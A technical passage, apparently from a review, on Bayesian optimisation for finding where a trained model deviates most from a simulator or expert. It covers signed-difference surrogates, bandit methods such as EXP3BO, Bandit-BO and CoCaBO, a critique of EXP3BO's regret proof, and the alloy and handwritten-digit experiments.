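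With β = 2, the next query is at 0.5, in the wide gap between the existing queries. With β = 0.5, it is at 1, next to the larger of the two known deviations. The choice changes at β = 1.16. Expected improvement also selects 1, but by such a small margin that a slightly different length scale could reverse the choice.

After the query, the new deviation joins y, and K gains a row and a column.

### What the plain method wastes

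The table also shows a fault in this surrogate. At x = 0 its mean is 0.057 and its standard deviation is 0.795, so it assigns about 47% probability to negative values, which a squared difference cannot take. *Bayesian Target-Vector Optimization for Efficient Parameter Reconstruction* (2022) makes this objection to fitting a Gaussian process to any squared error, and adds that such a surrogate ignores the individual values used to compute the error.

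This second loss matters more for a learned model, because the user can evaluate A(x) anywhere with almost no computation, so only a(x) is unknown. The plain method still fits its surrogate to (a(x) − A(x))² as if both parts were unknown, and it discards the sign of every difference it observes.

The remedy is to fit the Gaussian process to the signed difference, d(x) = a(x) − A(x), and then square that difference to get the deviation. If d is continuous and equals −0.5 at x = 0.3 and +0.5 at x = 0.7, it must be zero somewhere between them. The squares are 0.25 at both inputs, so the zero cannot be inferred from them.

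With a squared exponential kernel, ℓ = 0.5 and s² = 1, the two surrogates predict these squared deviations:

| Input | Surrogate fitted to the squares | Surrogate fitted to the signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

The surrogate fitted to the squares predicts a larger deviation in the middle, where the model is probably almost perfect, than at the edge. The signed surrogate fits the rise in the difference from left to right and extrapolates it for a while beyond 0.7. This extrapolation could be wrong, since d might level off, but x = 1 is clearly the better place to look.

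The only extra step is to compute the mean and variance of the squared difference. If the signed difference at x has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its square has mean μ² + σ² and variance 2σ⁴ + 4μ²σ². These are the formulas given earlier for an expert's noisy answers, with the surrogate's uncertainty in place of the noise.

*Bayesian Optimization for Function-Valued Responses under Min-Max Criteria* (Ahadi, Marzban and colleagues, 2025) derives these formulas and builds an acquisition function from them. The paper uses it to design devices whose response curve stays close to a target curve everywhere, but the formulas hold for any squared difference. An upper confidence bound is even simpler. If d(x) lies within βσ of μ, d(x)² is at most (|μ| + βσ)², so the search can query the input where |μ| + βσ is largest.

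This approach also handles the noise in an expert's answers better. The noise distorts the squared difference, but in the signed difference it averages out to zero and has the same variance everywhere, as the Gaussian process formulas assume.

### How much the signed difference helps

Astudillo and Frazier developed the general method in *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions* (2019). A *composite function* has the form g(h(x)), where h is slow to evaluate and g is known and fast. In a deviation search, h is the target a(x), and g subtracts A(x) and squares the result. The method fits the Gaussian process to h. To compute expected improvement, it draws many plausible values of h(x), applies g to each, and averages the improvements. In their tests, it reduced simple regret by several orders of magnitude compared with standard Bayesian optimisation, and matched the standard method's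 final result with less than a quarter of the evaluations. *Thinking inside the box* (2022) treats composite functions as one kind of *grey-box* optimisation, in which the user knows part of how the objective works.

In *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design*, Ye, Goli and colleagues (2026) prove that observing h adds nothing if g is one-to-one and both approaches start from the same assumptions about h, because each value of g then determines the value of h. Squaring is not one-to-one, since 0.25 can come from 0.5 or −0.5. In their simulations, with six input variables and 45 queries, modelling h reduced final regret by 99.8% when g was a square. Modelling h gave no significant gain for any of the five one-to-one functions they tried.

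The 99.8% reduction comes from searches for the smallest square, though, which lies where h is zero. A deviation search looks for the largest square, which lies where h is most extreme. Two other functions that Ye and colleagues tested, a third- and a fifth-degree polynomial, are probably a closer parallel, because their smallest values can also lie at an extreme of h. The reductions for these were 45% and 62%, which would still be well worth a few extra lines of code.

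The proof also implies that the gain shrinks when a model errs in only one direction. If a network always overestimates an alloy's strength, the sign of the difference never changes and so carries no information. The signed surrogate may still fit better, since the difference usually varies more gently than its square.

There is nothing to gain when running the learned model is the slow part, as in the searches over image distortions described earlier, because the model's outputs are then not available in advance. Deviations that combine many outputs are also difficult, because each output needs its own surrogate. Images of 128 by 128 pixels would need 16,384 surrogates, so *Scalable Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions for Image-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) replaces the pixels with a smaller set of summary values.

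### Deviations with kinks

Squaring is smooth, but many useful deviations are not. A metallurgist who considers overestimating an alloy's strength twice as bad as underestimating it could use

f(x) = max(2(A(x) − a(x)), a(x) − A(x))

Like the absolute difference, this function has a kink, which a smooth surrogate fitted directly to f will blur.

Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, solved the equivalent problem for robot controllers. Their safety requirements combine several conditions. One example is that a drone must stay below 3 metres whenever its battery is below 30%. If b is the battery level and h the height, the drone meets this requirement as long as

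max(b − 0.3, 3 − h) > 0

"Or" becomes a maximum and "and" becomes a minimum, so any such requirement is a tree of maxima and minima over smooth quantities. Ghosh and colleagues fit one Gaussian process to each quantity, compute a lower confidence bound for each, and combine the bounds using the tree. This gives a lower bound for the whole requirement, and they run the next simulation where that bound is lowest.

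They compared this with a single Gaussian process on a small test problem. The task was to find the minimum of max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65) for w between 0 and 10. With separate surrogates for the sine and the cosine, the search settled on the minimum within about 5 queries in all 15 runs. With one surrogate for the maximum of the two, it took more than 35 queries, and in 5 of the runs it had not settled after 50. In the case they illustrate, part of the true curve, including the minimum, lay outside the single surrogate's 95% band.

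The difference was also large on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, where a negative score is a failure. With 200 queries per run, the worst score averaged −0.54 with separate surrogates, −0.39 with a single surrogate and −0.04 with random sampling. For one of the two controllers tested, the single surrogate found fewer failures than random sampling, so a badly chosen surrogate can be worse than none if the aim is to collect many failures.

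The metallurgist's deviation is a simpler case because it contains only one unknown, a(x). One surrogate gives upper and lower bounds on a(x), and putting both into the formula for f gives an upper bound on the deviation that keeps the kink. The same method works for the absolute difference, because |d| is the maximum of d and −d, and it gives the upper bound |μ| + βσ found above.

### Modelling the target, and using the training data

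The surrogate can approximate either the signed difference a(x) − A(x) between the target and the learned model, or the target a(x) itself. If it approximates the target, subtracting A(x) from the predicted mean gives the mean of the difference, and the standard deviation stays the same. Fitting a zero-mean Gaussian process to the difference is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian process with prior mean A(x) to the target.

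Whether it is better to model the target or the signed difference depends on the learned model. If the network has captured most of a complicated target, the remaining difference is small and simple, so it is easier to fit. But if the network has added fluctuations that the target lacks, the difference is more complicated than the target. *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2019) illustrates both cases. It also adds a second kernel that compares the network's outputs instead of its inputs, so that errors can be related wherever the network gives similar outputs. A deviation search can do the same without extra queries, because the network can be evaluated at any input.

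The choice matters when the user wants to start from the training data. The alloy network's developers already had 1,000 answers from the simulator, probably more than the search would need, but Gopakumar and colleagues started each search from random inputs. Ignoring the *residuals*, the signed differences at the training inputs, seems wasteful because computing them requires no new simulator runs.

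Qiu and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to a trained network's residuals. On twelve real datasets, it gave reliable estimates of uncertainty, and adding the predicted residual to the network's output made the predictions more accurate. On a small yacht dataset, for example, the average error fell from 2.30 to 1.46. However, these results are for typical inputs, and a search for the largest error is meant to find unusual ones.

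Residuals are misleading for that purpose because training has made them small. In the extreme case, a large network reproduces every training answer exactly, so all its residuals are zero. Each zero is the correct deviation at its input, but together they are a biased sample. A kernel fitted to them would have almost no variance, so the surrogate would predict zero deviation everywhere, with almost no uncertainty to guide exploration.

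One way round this is to use residuals from held-back test data, which training has not shrunk. The other is to model the target a(x) itself, because training the network does not change the target's values. The Gaussian process surrogate then learns from the 1,000 answers how the target varies, and predicts a large deviation wherever the network departs from the surrogate's interpolation of the same data. A user with plenty of training data and few queries available therefore has good reason to model a(x) rather than the difference.

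Training data seldom cover the search domain evenly, because they come from past cases or from whatever someone chose to simulate. *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) illustrates how evenly spread starting points keep the uncertainty low throughout the domain and let the surrogate represent distant regions. A search that starts from training data should therefore still place some initial queries in the gaps. With very large training sets, the matrix inversion again takes a lot of computation. Qiu and colleagues reduce the work from the order of n³ to nm² with a *sparse* Gaussian process, which summarises the n data points by a much smaller number m of representative ones.

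## Searching a model with several outputs

So far the learned model has had a single output. The alloy network actually predicts the amounts of 16 phases, and it can be accurate on one phase and poor on another. If a model has C outputs, each output c has its own target, its own prediction and its own deviation:

f_c(x) = (a_c(x) − A_c(x))²

The search has to find the output and input that together give the largest deviation, f*. Deviations can be compared across outputs only if the outputs share a scale, as amounts of phases do. If a model predicted strength in megapascals and density in grams per cubic centimetre, strength would probably have the largest error simply because its numbers are larger. The user would first have to divide each error by the tolerance for that output.

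Averaging the deviations over the outputs would turn the problem back into an ordinary search, but that search can miss the worst error. Suppose the deviation at one mixture is 0.8 for one phase and 0.05 for the other 15, for an average of 0.097, while at another mixture it is 0.1 for all 16 phases. A search for the largest average would choose the second mixture, although its worst error is only an eighth as large. Gopakumar and colleagues expected uneven errors in alloys because there is less data on the rarer phases. They also trained the network to minimise the average error over all the phases, so each phase's error had a weight of only one sixteenth.

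Running a full search for each output would find the worst error but waste most of the queries. At 200 queries per search, searching 16 phases takes 3,200 queries, 3,000 of which go to phases that do not have the largest error. Gopakumar and colleagues therefore proposed EXP3BO, an algorithm meant to identify the worst output while the searches are still running and give it more of the remaining queries.

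### When one query reveals every output

EXP3BO assumes that each query reveals the deviation of only one output. This is true when each output needs its own laboratory test. It is also true in the digit experiment, where each "output" is the error rate on images of one digit and the model has to process each digit's images separately.

The alloy problem looks different because the network's training data gave the amounts of all 16 phases for each mixture, which suggests that one run of the simulator returns them all. The user should then keep all 16 outputs and fit a separate surrogate to each, using the full set of queries. The user can next query the input with the highest upper confidence bound on any output, much as Ghosh and colleagues combined the parts of a robot's safety requirement. After 1,000 queries, each surrogate would have 1,000 observations, compared with an average of about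 62 if each query counted for only one phase.

### EXP3BO step by step

EXP3BO treats the choice of output as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms, sees the reward from that arm only, and tries to find the best arm without wasting too many pulls. Each output is an arm, and pulling it means running one more step of Bayesian optimisation on that output. The reward is the output's *record*, the largest deviation found for it so far.

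A record never falls, so successive rewards are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, as common bandit rules such as UCB1 assume. Another rule, Hedge, needs to see the reward of every arm in every round. Gopakumar and colleagues chose EXP3 because it needs neither condition. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every output the same weight, w_c = 1.
2. Compute the probability of choosing each output, p_c = (1 − η) w_c / (w₁ + … + w_C) + η/C.
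3. Draw one output at random with these probabilities.
4. Maximise the acquisition function of that output's own surrogate to choose an input.
5. Query that output at that input, and add the deviation to that output's data.
6. Take the output's record g as the reward, and divide it by the probability of choosing the output: ĝ = g/p_c.
7. Multiply the output's weight by exp(ηĝ/C), leave the other weights alone, and return to step 2 until the budget of T queries runs out.

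The division in step 6 compensates for how rarely the algorithm chooses some outputs. When the algorithm chooses an output that had a 1% chance, it credits that output with a hundred times its record. On average, the output therefore gains credit at the same rate as one with the same record that the algorithm always chooses.

The rate parameter η controls both how fast the weights change and how much random exploration remains:

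η = √(C ln C / ((e − 1)T))

For 16 phases and 1,000 queries, η is about 0.16, and the term η/C gives every phase at least a 1% chance of being chosen in each round. At the start, each phase has a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625. If the first phase chosen gives a reward of 0.6, then ĝ is 0.6/0.0625 = 9.6, and the phase's weight rises from 1 to exp(0.16 × 9.6/16), or about 1.10. Its probability rises to about 0.067, and each other phase's probability falls to about 0.062.

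Later changes are also gradual. Suppose the worst phase has a record of 0.9 throughout and the other 15 have records of 0.6. The worst phase's weight grows by about 0.3% per round relative to each of the others. After 1,000 rounds, its probability is a little under one half, and it has received roughly 200 queries, compared with 62 under an equal split.

These figures depend on the units of the deviation, because EXP3 assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If the first reward were 60 (the same 0.6 written as a percentage), the weight would rise about 15,000-fold and the phase's probability would jump to 0.85 after a single query. The published pseudocode does not rescale the rewards; the step called normalising only divides them by p_c. The scale is obvious for an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. If the error is unbounded, the user has to guess an upper limit on it before searching for its maximum.

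### The regret theorem

Gopakumar and colleagues state that EXP3BO's expected simple regret after T queries is at most of the order of

√(γ_T ln T / T) + √(C ln C / T)

Here γ_T is the *maximum information gain*, a measure of how much T queries can reveal about a function under the chosen kernel. The first term is the bound for a search on a single output, and the second is the price of not knowing which output is worst. They compare this with *round-robin* search, which queries the outputs in turn and so gives each of them T/C queries. Its bound is of the order of

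√(C γ_T ln T / T)

Round-robin search therefore multiplies the single-output bound by √C, which is 4 for the alloy network, whereas EXP3BO only adds a term to it.

That added term is not small at realistic budgets. *Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs* (Ru, Alvi and colleagues, 2020) restates the EXP3 guarantee with its constant. With rewards of at most 1, the total reward over T queries and C outputs falls short of the best single output's total by at most 2.63√(TC ln C) on average. For 16 outputs and 1,000 queries, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.55 per query on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 31,000 queries.

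### Two gaps in the proof

Two steps in the theorem's proof do not hold. These objections come from working through the published argument, not from a critique in the literature.

One faulty step relies on the average reward over all rounds being no larger than the reward in the final round. This would hold if the algorithm always chose the same output, because an output's record never falls, but EXP3BO chooses at random up to the end. If it queries a phase with a record of 0.9 for 999 rounds and then draws a phase with a record of 0.2, the average reward is 0.899 and the final reward is 0.2. The step is easy to repair by replacing the final reward with the largest deviation found on any output, which is what the user will report and is always at least as large as the average reward.

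The other fault is more serious. The proof requires the worst output's record, averaged over all T rounds, to be close to f*. To show this, it uses the regret bound for a single-output search, which assumes that the search queries its one output in every round. EXP3BO queries the worst output in only some rounds, and that output's record cannot rise in the others.

Suppose the first query of phase A sets a record of 0.5, and later queries never improve it. Phase B's record starts at 0.1 but would reach 1 after 50 queries. If EXP3BO has queried B only ten times, B's record may still be 0.1. The EXP3 guarantee compares the algorithm's rewards with the records as they stood at each round, so choosing A every time is ideal by that standard. The simple regret is still 0.5, because the true maximum is 1 and the search has found only 0.5.

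EXP3BO's minimum probability does give a weaker guarantee. Each output receives at least ηT/C queries on average, which is about 10 out of 1,000 for the alloy network. This number grows with the square root of T, so the regret still approaches zero under the usual assumptions. However, the guaranteed rate is much slower than the theorem's, at about T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/2) if γ_T and logarithms are ignored. Round-robin search guarantees each phase 62 queries out of 1,000, while EXP3BO's minimum probability guarantees that many only with a budget of about 39,000.

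The claim that EXP3BO has a better guarantee than round-robin search is therefore unproved. The algorithm still did better than round-robin search in the alloy experiment.

### Bandits whose rewards grow with use

Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022) study bandits with rewards of this kind in *Stochastic Rising Bandits*. They distinguish rewards that change as time passes from *rested* rewards, which change only when the player pulls the arm. EXP3BO's records are rested. For rested rewards that never fall, Metelli and colleagues prove that no strategy can do well on every problem, because the player cannot tell whether an arm that has stopped improving is about to improve again. There is a problem with two arms on which any strategy loses at least about γT/12 in total reward, where γ is the largest possible rise from one pull to the next.

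This result suggests that a correct proof of the EXP3BO theorem would have to assume something about how each record grows. It does not refute the theorem, because it concerns total reward instead of the best value found, and it allows patterns of growth that a Gaussian process might make very improbable.

The usual assumption is that returns diminish, so each pull raises an arm's reward by no more than the one before. Metelli and colleagues can then estimate the highest reward an arm could be giving by now if the player had pulled it in every round, by assuming that its latest gain was repeated in each round it missed. In *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) instead project the latest gain forward to the end of the budget. Their problem has the same structure as EXP3BO's. They choose among machine-learning algorithms, tune each one with a separate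 Bayesian optimisation, and use the best result so far as the reward.

Li and colleagues' rule drops an arm when the most it could reach with the remaining queries is no better than what another arm has already reached. For example, if an output's record is 0.4, its last gain was 0.002 and 100 queries remain, it can reach at most 0.4 + 100 × 0.002 = 0.6, so the rule drops it if another output has already reached 0.7. They prove that the rule does at least as well as dividing the queries equally if T/C queries per arm are enough to tell the best arm from the rest.

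Assuming diminishing returns is risky in a deviation search. In a single run, the largest error found so far can stay flat for dozens of queries and then jump when the search reaches a new region of high error. While it is flat, the latest gain is zero, so the rule predicts no further improvement and may drop the output that has the largest error. The curves that Li and colleagues show are smooth because they average 50 runs. Their method reduces the problem by averaging the gain over several recent pulls, but a long enough flat stretch would bring that average to zero too. EXP3BO has an advantage here because it never drops an output entirely.

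Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, work on the *max k-armed bandit*, in which only the largest reward counts, as it does in a deviation search. Their rule, MaxUCB, pulls the arm with the highest value of

record + (α ln t / n)²

where t is the current round, n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm, and α is usually 0.5. In round 500, an arm with 5 pulls gets a bonus of 0.39 and an arm with 50 pulls gets 0.004, so the rule soon concentrates on the arms with the highest records.

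That suits the tuning of machine-learning models, where Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that many settings perform almost as well as the best one, so a few pulls show roughly what an arm can achieve. When a deviation has a narrow peak, almost all its values are far below the maximum, so a few pulls are unlikely to show how large it can get. Their analysis also assumes that the distribution of rewards stays the same over time. On a benchmark that included datasets where the best arm changed during the search, the rule of Li and colleagues performed better on average.

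The best output to search can also depend on the budget, as *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (2025) notes for max k-armed bandits in general. A phase with a moderate error that is easy to find may be the best choice for 50 queries but a poor one for 1,000. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) accounts for this by judging a strategy on the arm it recommends when a fixed budget runs out. This criterion is closer to the aim of a deviation search than total reward is, but the method again assumes diminishing returns.

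### Bandit-BO

All these bandit rules choose an output based on its past rewards, without using its surrogate's predictions for inputs that nobody has queried. Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Categorical and Category-Specific Continuous Inputs*, introduce Bandit-BO, which uses the surrogate to choose both the output and the input. They designed it for any search over a category and some continuous inputs, and for a model with several outputs, the category is the output.

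Bandit-BO extends Thompson sampling to several surrogates. In each round, it draws one random function from each output's surrogate, then queries the output and input where the highest drawn value occurs. It has no weights or rate parameter to set. An output whose observed values are low can still be chosen if its surrogate is uncertain, because some of the functions drawn from it will have high peaks.

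Nguyen and colleagues bound the *Bayesian regret*, which is the expected total regret when the deviations are random functions drawn from the assumed Gaussian processes. If γ_T grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1, the bound is of the order of

√(C T^(α+1) ln T)

One step of the proof is doubtful because it treats a bound on an average as a limit that holds every time. The conclusion still holds, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, because Bandit-BO is the same as ordinary Thompson sampling over pairs of output and input, so the standard result for Thompson sampling covers it.

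Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Bandit-BO is significantly better than dividing the budget equally, because the total regret of equal division grows in proportion to T. Total regret counts every query, but in a deviation search only the largest deviation found matters, and a query on a harmless output merely uses up one query. Dividing Bandit-BO's bound on total regret by T gives a bound on simple regret, √(C T^(α−1) ln T). Substituting T^α for γ_T in the round-robin bound given earlier produces the same expression. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect Bandit-BO to find a larger deviation than round-robin search, although it may well do so in practice.

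### CoCaBO

EXP3BO and Bandit-BO both fit a separate surrogate to each output, so a query on one phase reveals nothing about the others. Ru and colleagues object that this splits the data into small subsets. Their method, CoCaBO, keeps EXP3 for choosing the category but fits one surrogate to all the data. For a single choice among C outputs, its kernel is

k = (1 − λ)(k_h + k_x) + λ k_h k_x

Here k_x is an ordinary kernel on the inputs, and k_h is 1 when two observations come from the same output and 0 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the outputs share:

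- With λ = 1, different outputs are unrelated, as in EXP3BO.
- With λ = 0, all outputs follow one common curve, and each is shifted up or down by its own constant.
- With λ = 0.5 and k_x scaled to a maximum of 1, the deviations of two outputs at the same input have a correlation of one third.

Sharing helps if the model tends to fail on several outputs at the same inputs. This is plausible for phases, because the amounts of all phases in an alloy add up to a fixed total. If the network overestimates one phase, it must underestimate others, provided that its predictions add up to that total. Squared deviations would then tend to rise together, but signed differences would often have opposite signs. The CoCaBO kernel cannot represent such negative correlations, so it does not work well with the signed-difference surrogate recommended earlier. Nguyen and colleagues mention an alternative, the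 *multi-task Gaussian process*, which multiplies k_x by a table of covariances between outputs, and these can be negative.

### Later comparisons

EXP3BO appears in several later benchmarks, though they test the optimisation of artificial functions and model settings instead of a search for deviations. Ru and colleagues gave each method 200 queries after its starting points. Zhu and Bemporad (2023), in *Global and Preference-based Optimization with Mixed Variables using Piecewise Affine Surrogates*, later read the results off the published graphs. The numbers are therefore approximate and do not come from an independent rerun. Higher is better:

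| Problem | Categories | EXP3BO | CoCaBO, λ = 0.5 | CoCaBO, λ fitted | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function, 2 choices | 15 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Artificial function, 3 choices | 60 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy of a digit classifier | 8 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.965 | unknown |

EXP3BO did worst, relative to the maximum, on the problem with 60 categories, where 200 queries allow only about three per category. With 8 categories, it beat one version of CoCaBO and came close to the other. This fits the objection about splitting the data. An alloy search with 16 phases and 1,000 queries has about 62 per phase, more than in any of these tests, but it also has more inputs to search.

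Zuo, Dezfouli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimisation for Mixed-Variable Inputs using Value Proposals*, compared EXP3BO, Bandit-BO and CoCaBO with a new method. It finds the input with the highest expected improvement in each category and then queries the category with the highest score, so it doesn't need a separate bandit rule. They report that it did best on all seven of their problems, including simulated chemical reactions. It also chose the best categories more often than every other method except Bandit-BO. EXP3BO and Bandit-BO started with three points per category, or 180 on the 60-category problem, while the new method started with 24.

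The same approach works for a model with several outputs if expected improvement is measured against the largest deviation found on any of them. Suppose that deviation is 0.9, and the largest found on each of two other phases is 0.3. At its most promising input, each of these two phases has a predicted deviation of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for one and 0.6 for the other. The expected improvement is 0.00008 for the first and 0.05 for the second. EXP3 would give both the same reward because their largest deviations are equal. Scoring all 16 phases requires maximising the acquisition function 16 times per round, but it needs no extra answers from the gold standard.

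## What the first experiments found

Gopakumar and colleagues tried their methods on two trained models, the alloy network and a network that reads handwritten digits. For each model they first searched for the largest error averaged over the outputs, then used EXP3BO to look for the largest error on any single output. Each result combines ten runs from different random starting points, which reduces the effect of any one starting point. However, they tested only one trained network per problem, so the results don't show how much the worst error varies between training runs.

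### The alloy network

The alloy network had two hidden layers, of 14 and 36 units, and the team trained it on 1,000 mixtures computed by Thermocalc. They chose its 16 output phases with advice from alloy experts. To get one number per mixture, they used the root-mean-square error over the 16 phases.

The largest such error on the training mixtures was 0.27. Bayesian optimisation found a mixture with an error of 0.59 in about 200 queries, a fifth of the number of simulator answers used for training. The two mixtures are very different:

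| Element | Worst training mixture (%) | Mixture found by the search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Copper | 2.06 | 6.04 |
| Magnesium | 0.18 | 4.89 |
| Titanium | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Zinc | 8.25 | 6.95 |
| Manganese | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Silicon | 0.56 | 2.51 |

The mixture found by the search has 27 times as much magnesium and over four times as much silicon as the worst training mixture. The seven elements make up 22% of it, compared with 13% of the training mixture. A developer who studied only the worst training cases would have looked for the fault in the wrong part of the domain.

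The largest training error is a weak baseline. The network was fitted to those 1,000 mixtures, so its errors on them are probably smaller than elsewhere. Even without that effect, the largest error in any sample is almost certainly below the largest in the whole domain. Finding an error above 0.27 therefore doesn't show that the search is better than drawing more mixtures at random.

Still, the size of the network suggests that the first problem was minor. The network had 1,244 adjustable weights and biases, too few to memorise the 16,000 phase amounts in the training data. If its errors on new random mixtures followed the same distribution as its errors on the training mixtures, then among 200 new mixtures and the 1,000 old ones, each would be equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that at least one new mixture had an error above 0.27 would be only one in six, and the chance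 of an error as large as 0.59 would be smaller still.

This is fairly good indirect evidence for the search, but it depends on how the training mixtures were chosen, which Gopakumar and colleagues do not state. The argument holds if the mixtures were spread evenly over the permitted ranges, but if they were clustered around common alloys, a few random mixtures from the rest of the domain might have had errors far above 0.27. The errors also have no stated units or tolerance, so a metallurgist could not tell from these figures whether an error of 0.59 would spoil a design.

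### Errors on a single phase

When Gopakumar and colleagues treated each phase separately, the largest training error was 0.75. EXP3BO found an error of 1.05, again at a very different mixture. This error was in a phase labelled AL12MN, a compound of aluminium and manganese, which EXP3BO queried more than any other phase.

Together, the two alloy results also show that the network's error at the mixture found by the first search is spread across several phases. A root-mean-square error of 0.59 over 16 phases means that the squared errors add up to about 5.6. If no phase is ever wrong by more than 1.05, no squared error can exceed about 1.1, so at least five phases must be wrong at that mixture. Collecting more data on one phase would therefore not fix the problem.

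Gopakumar and colleagues compared EXP3BO with three other methods, using up to 1,000 queries:

- Round-robin search.
- Random choice of a phase in each round, followed by a step of Bayesian optimisation on that phase.
- SMAC, an established optimiser whose surrogate is a *random forest*, an average of many decision trees, instead of a Gaussian process.

EXP3BO found larger errors than all three. It also came close to an "oracle" that was given the worst phase in advance and used every query on it. The team had identified that phase by running a separate Bayesian search on each of the 16. The oracle is therefore a good test of how well EXP3BO chooses among phases, but it does not establish the true maximum, because it would also have missed any narrow spike that the separate searches missed.

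The team had expected larger errors on rarer phases. They do not report how common AL12MN was in the training data, so the result is not evidence for or against that expectation.

### The digit network

The second model was LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s. Gopakumar and colleagues trained it on 54,051 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after removing the 9s. Before training, they sheared each image by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2 in each direction, then rotated it by a random angle. The network's mean training error was 4.1%.

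Each query measured the error rate under one distortion. Grid search, which tests every combination of a few chosen values, gave a lower maximum than Bayesian optimisation:

| Method | Largest error | Horizontal shear | Vertical shear | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 5.7% | −0.2 | −0.2 | 3° |
| Bayesian optimisation | 7.1% | 0.088 | −0.2 | 175.7° |

The size of the grid is not reported. A regular grid that starts at 0° and includes 3° must have steps of 3° or less, and so at least 120 rotations. With two values for each shear, it would have at least 480 settings, more than the 400 queries of the Bayesian search. So grid search may well have had the larger budget.

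Even so, grid search is easy to beat. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) tuned neural networks and found that 8 random trials did as well as or better than grid searches averaging 100 trials. A grid wastes queries when only some of the variables matter. If the error depended mostly on horizontal shear, for example, a grid with two shear values would test each of them hundreds of times, whereas 480 random settings would test 480 different values. The improvement from 5.7% to 7.1% therefore does not show that Bayesian optimisation would have beaten random search.

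When Gopakumar and colleagues treated each digit separately, EXP3BO picked out the 2 as the digit with the highest error. It did better than SMAC over 500 queries, but round-robin search and random choice of a digit did about as well as EXP3BO. They attribute this similar performance to shearing and rotation, which cause confusion between 2, 7 and 4. If several digits have similar worst errors, a method loses little by searching the wrong one.

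### Doubts about the choice of output

A referee asked Gopakumar and colleagues why round-robin search was faster than the bandit method in their submitted draft's experiments, with competitive final results. The draft used the Hedge rule instead of EXP3, so not all of the referee's comments apply to the published results. EXP3BO has a clear lead in the published alloy test, but the question remains for the digits.

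The paper's explanation is plausible, but the query budget may also explain the result. Dividing 500 queries among nine digits gives each about 56, or about 19 for each of the three distortion variables, which is within the "tens of samples per dimension" that Gopakumar and colleagues say Bayesian optimisation commonly needs. Round-robin search could probably find the worst distortion for every digit, leaving EXP3BO little to gain from choosing which digits to query. In the alloy test, an equal split gives each phase only about nine queries per variable, so a good choice of phase matters more.

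The referee also thought the bandit focused too heavily on one output. This was surprising for the digits, because a network can confuse 1 with 7, or 3 with 5 or 8, yet the search explored some of these digits much less. Hoffman and colleagues saw a similar lack of exploration in 2011, when they used Hedge to choose between acquisition functions.

In the published digit test, EXP3BO seems to have hardly favoured any digit. It chose none more than about 70 times, compared with 56 under an equal split. The scale of the rewards may be the cause. Suppose EXP3BO received error rates as fractions, and the record was 0.15 for the digit 2 and 0.07 for every other digit throughout. After 500 rounds, the weight of the 2 would be only about twice that of each other digit, and EXP3BO would have chosen it about 72 times. Rewards in the alloy test were closer to 1, which allows the weights to differ more.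 Dividing each digit's error rate by a plausible upper limit, such as 0.2, would have made the bandit learn faster.

The same referee found it odd that the hardest setting for the digits had almost no horizontal displacement or rotation. That comment no longer applies to the published result of the Bayesian search, where the digits are nearly upside down and the vertical shear is at its limit.

### What random search would have found

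None of the 2018 tests includes a random search over the inputs. Round-robin search and random choice of an output both use Bayesian optimisation to choose the input, so comparisons with them test only how to divide queries among outputs. Bergstra and Bengio call random search the natural baseline for judging adaptive methods, and it would have been easy to add to the digit experiment, which needs no proprietary simulator.

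Part of the missing comparison can be calculated. If a zone fills 1% of the domain's volume, each uniformly random input misses it with probability 0.99. The probability that at least one of T inputs hits it is

1 − 0.99^T

Random search has an 87% chance of finding an input among the worst 1% if it tries 200 inputs, and a 98% chance if it tries 400, whatever the number of variables. It would therefore almost certainly have found one with the budget of the single-output searches.

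This is consistent with the earlier estimate that random search needs 10¹⁴ inputs for the alloy network, which was for a zone 1% as wide as the domain in each direction. A cube that fills 1% of the volume of a seven-variable domain is much larger, at 52% of the domain's width in each direction. Random search will find a fault that extends over half the range of every element, but has practically no chance of finding one confined to a hundredth of each range. Nobody can say which case the alloy problem resembles without knowing the shape of the network's error.

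An input can be among the worst 1% and still have an error far below the maximum. Roy and colleagues measured this for their simulated optical networks, which have 32 variables. Their targeted search found errors 1.08 to 3.06 times an upper estimate of the threshold for the worst 1% of devices. Adding random samples helped little. In the four networks where they drew 100,000 random devices, the worst had only 47% to 68% of the error that the search had found.

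That search did not use Bayesian optimisation, and its 16,256 evaluations per network would be too many for a slow simulator. One of its components, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, is closer to Bayesian optimisation because it uses only function values, not slopes. For five of the six ways of training the networks, CMA-ES reached 73% to 90% of the highest known error after 1,200 evaluations. The worst of 1,000 random devices reached 42% to 71%. So a guided search can beat random search with a similar number of evaluations when there are many variables, although 1,200 is three times the 400 queries used in each 2018 search for the largest average error.

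### A direct comparison

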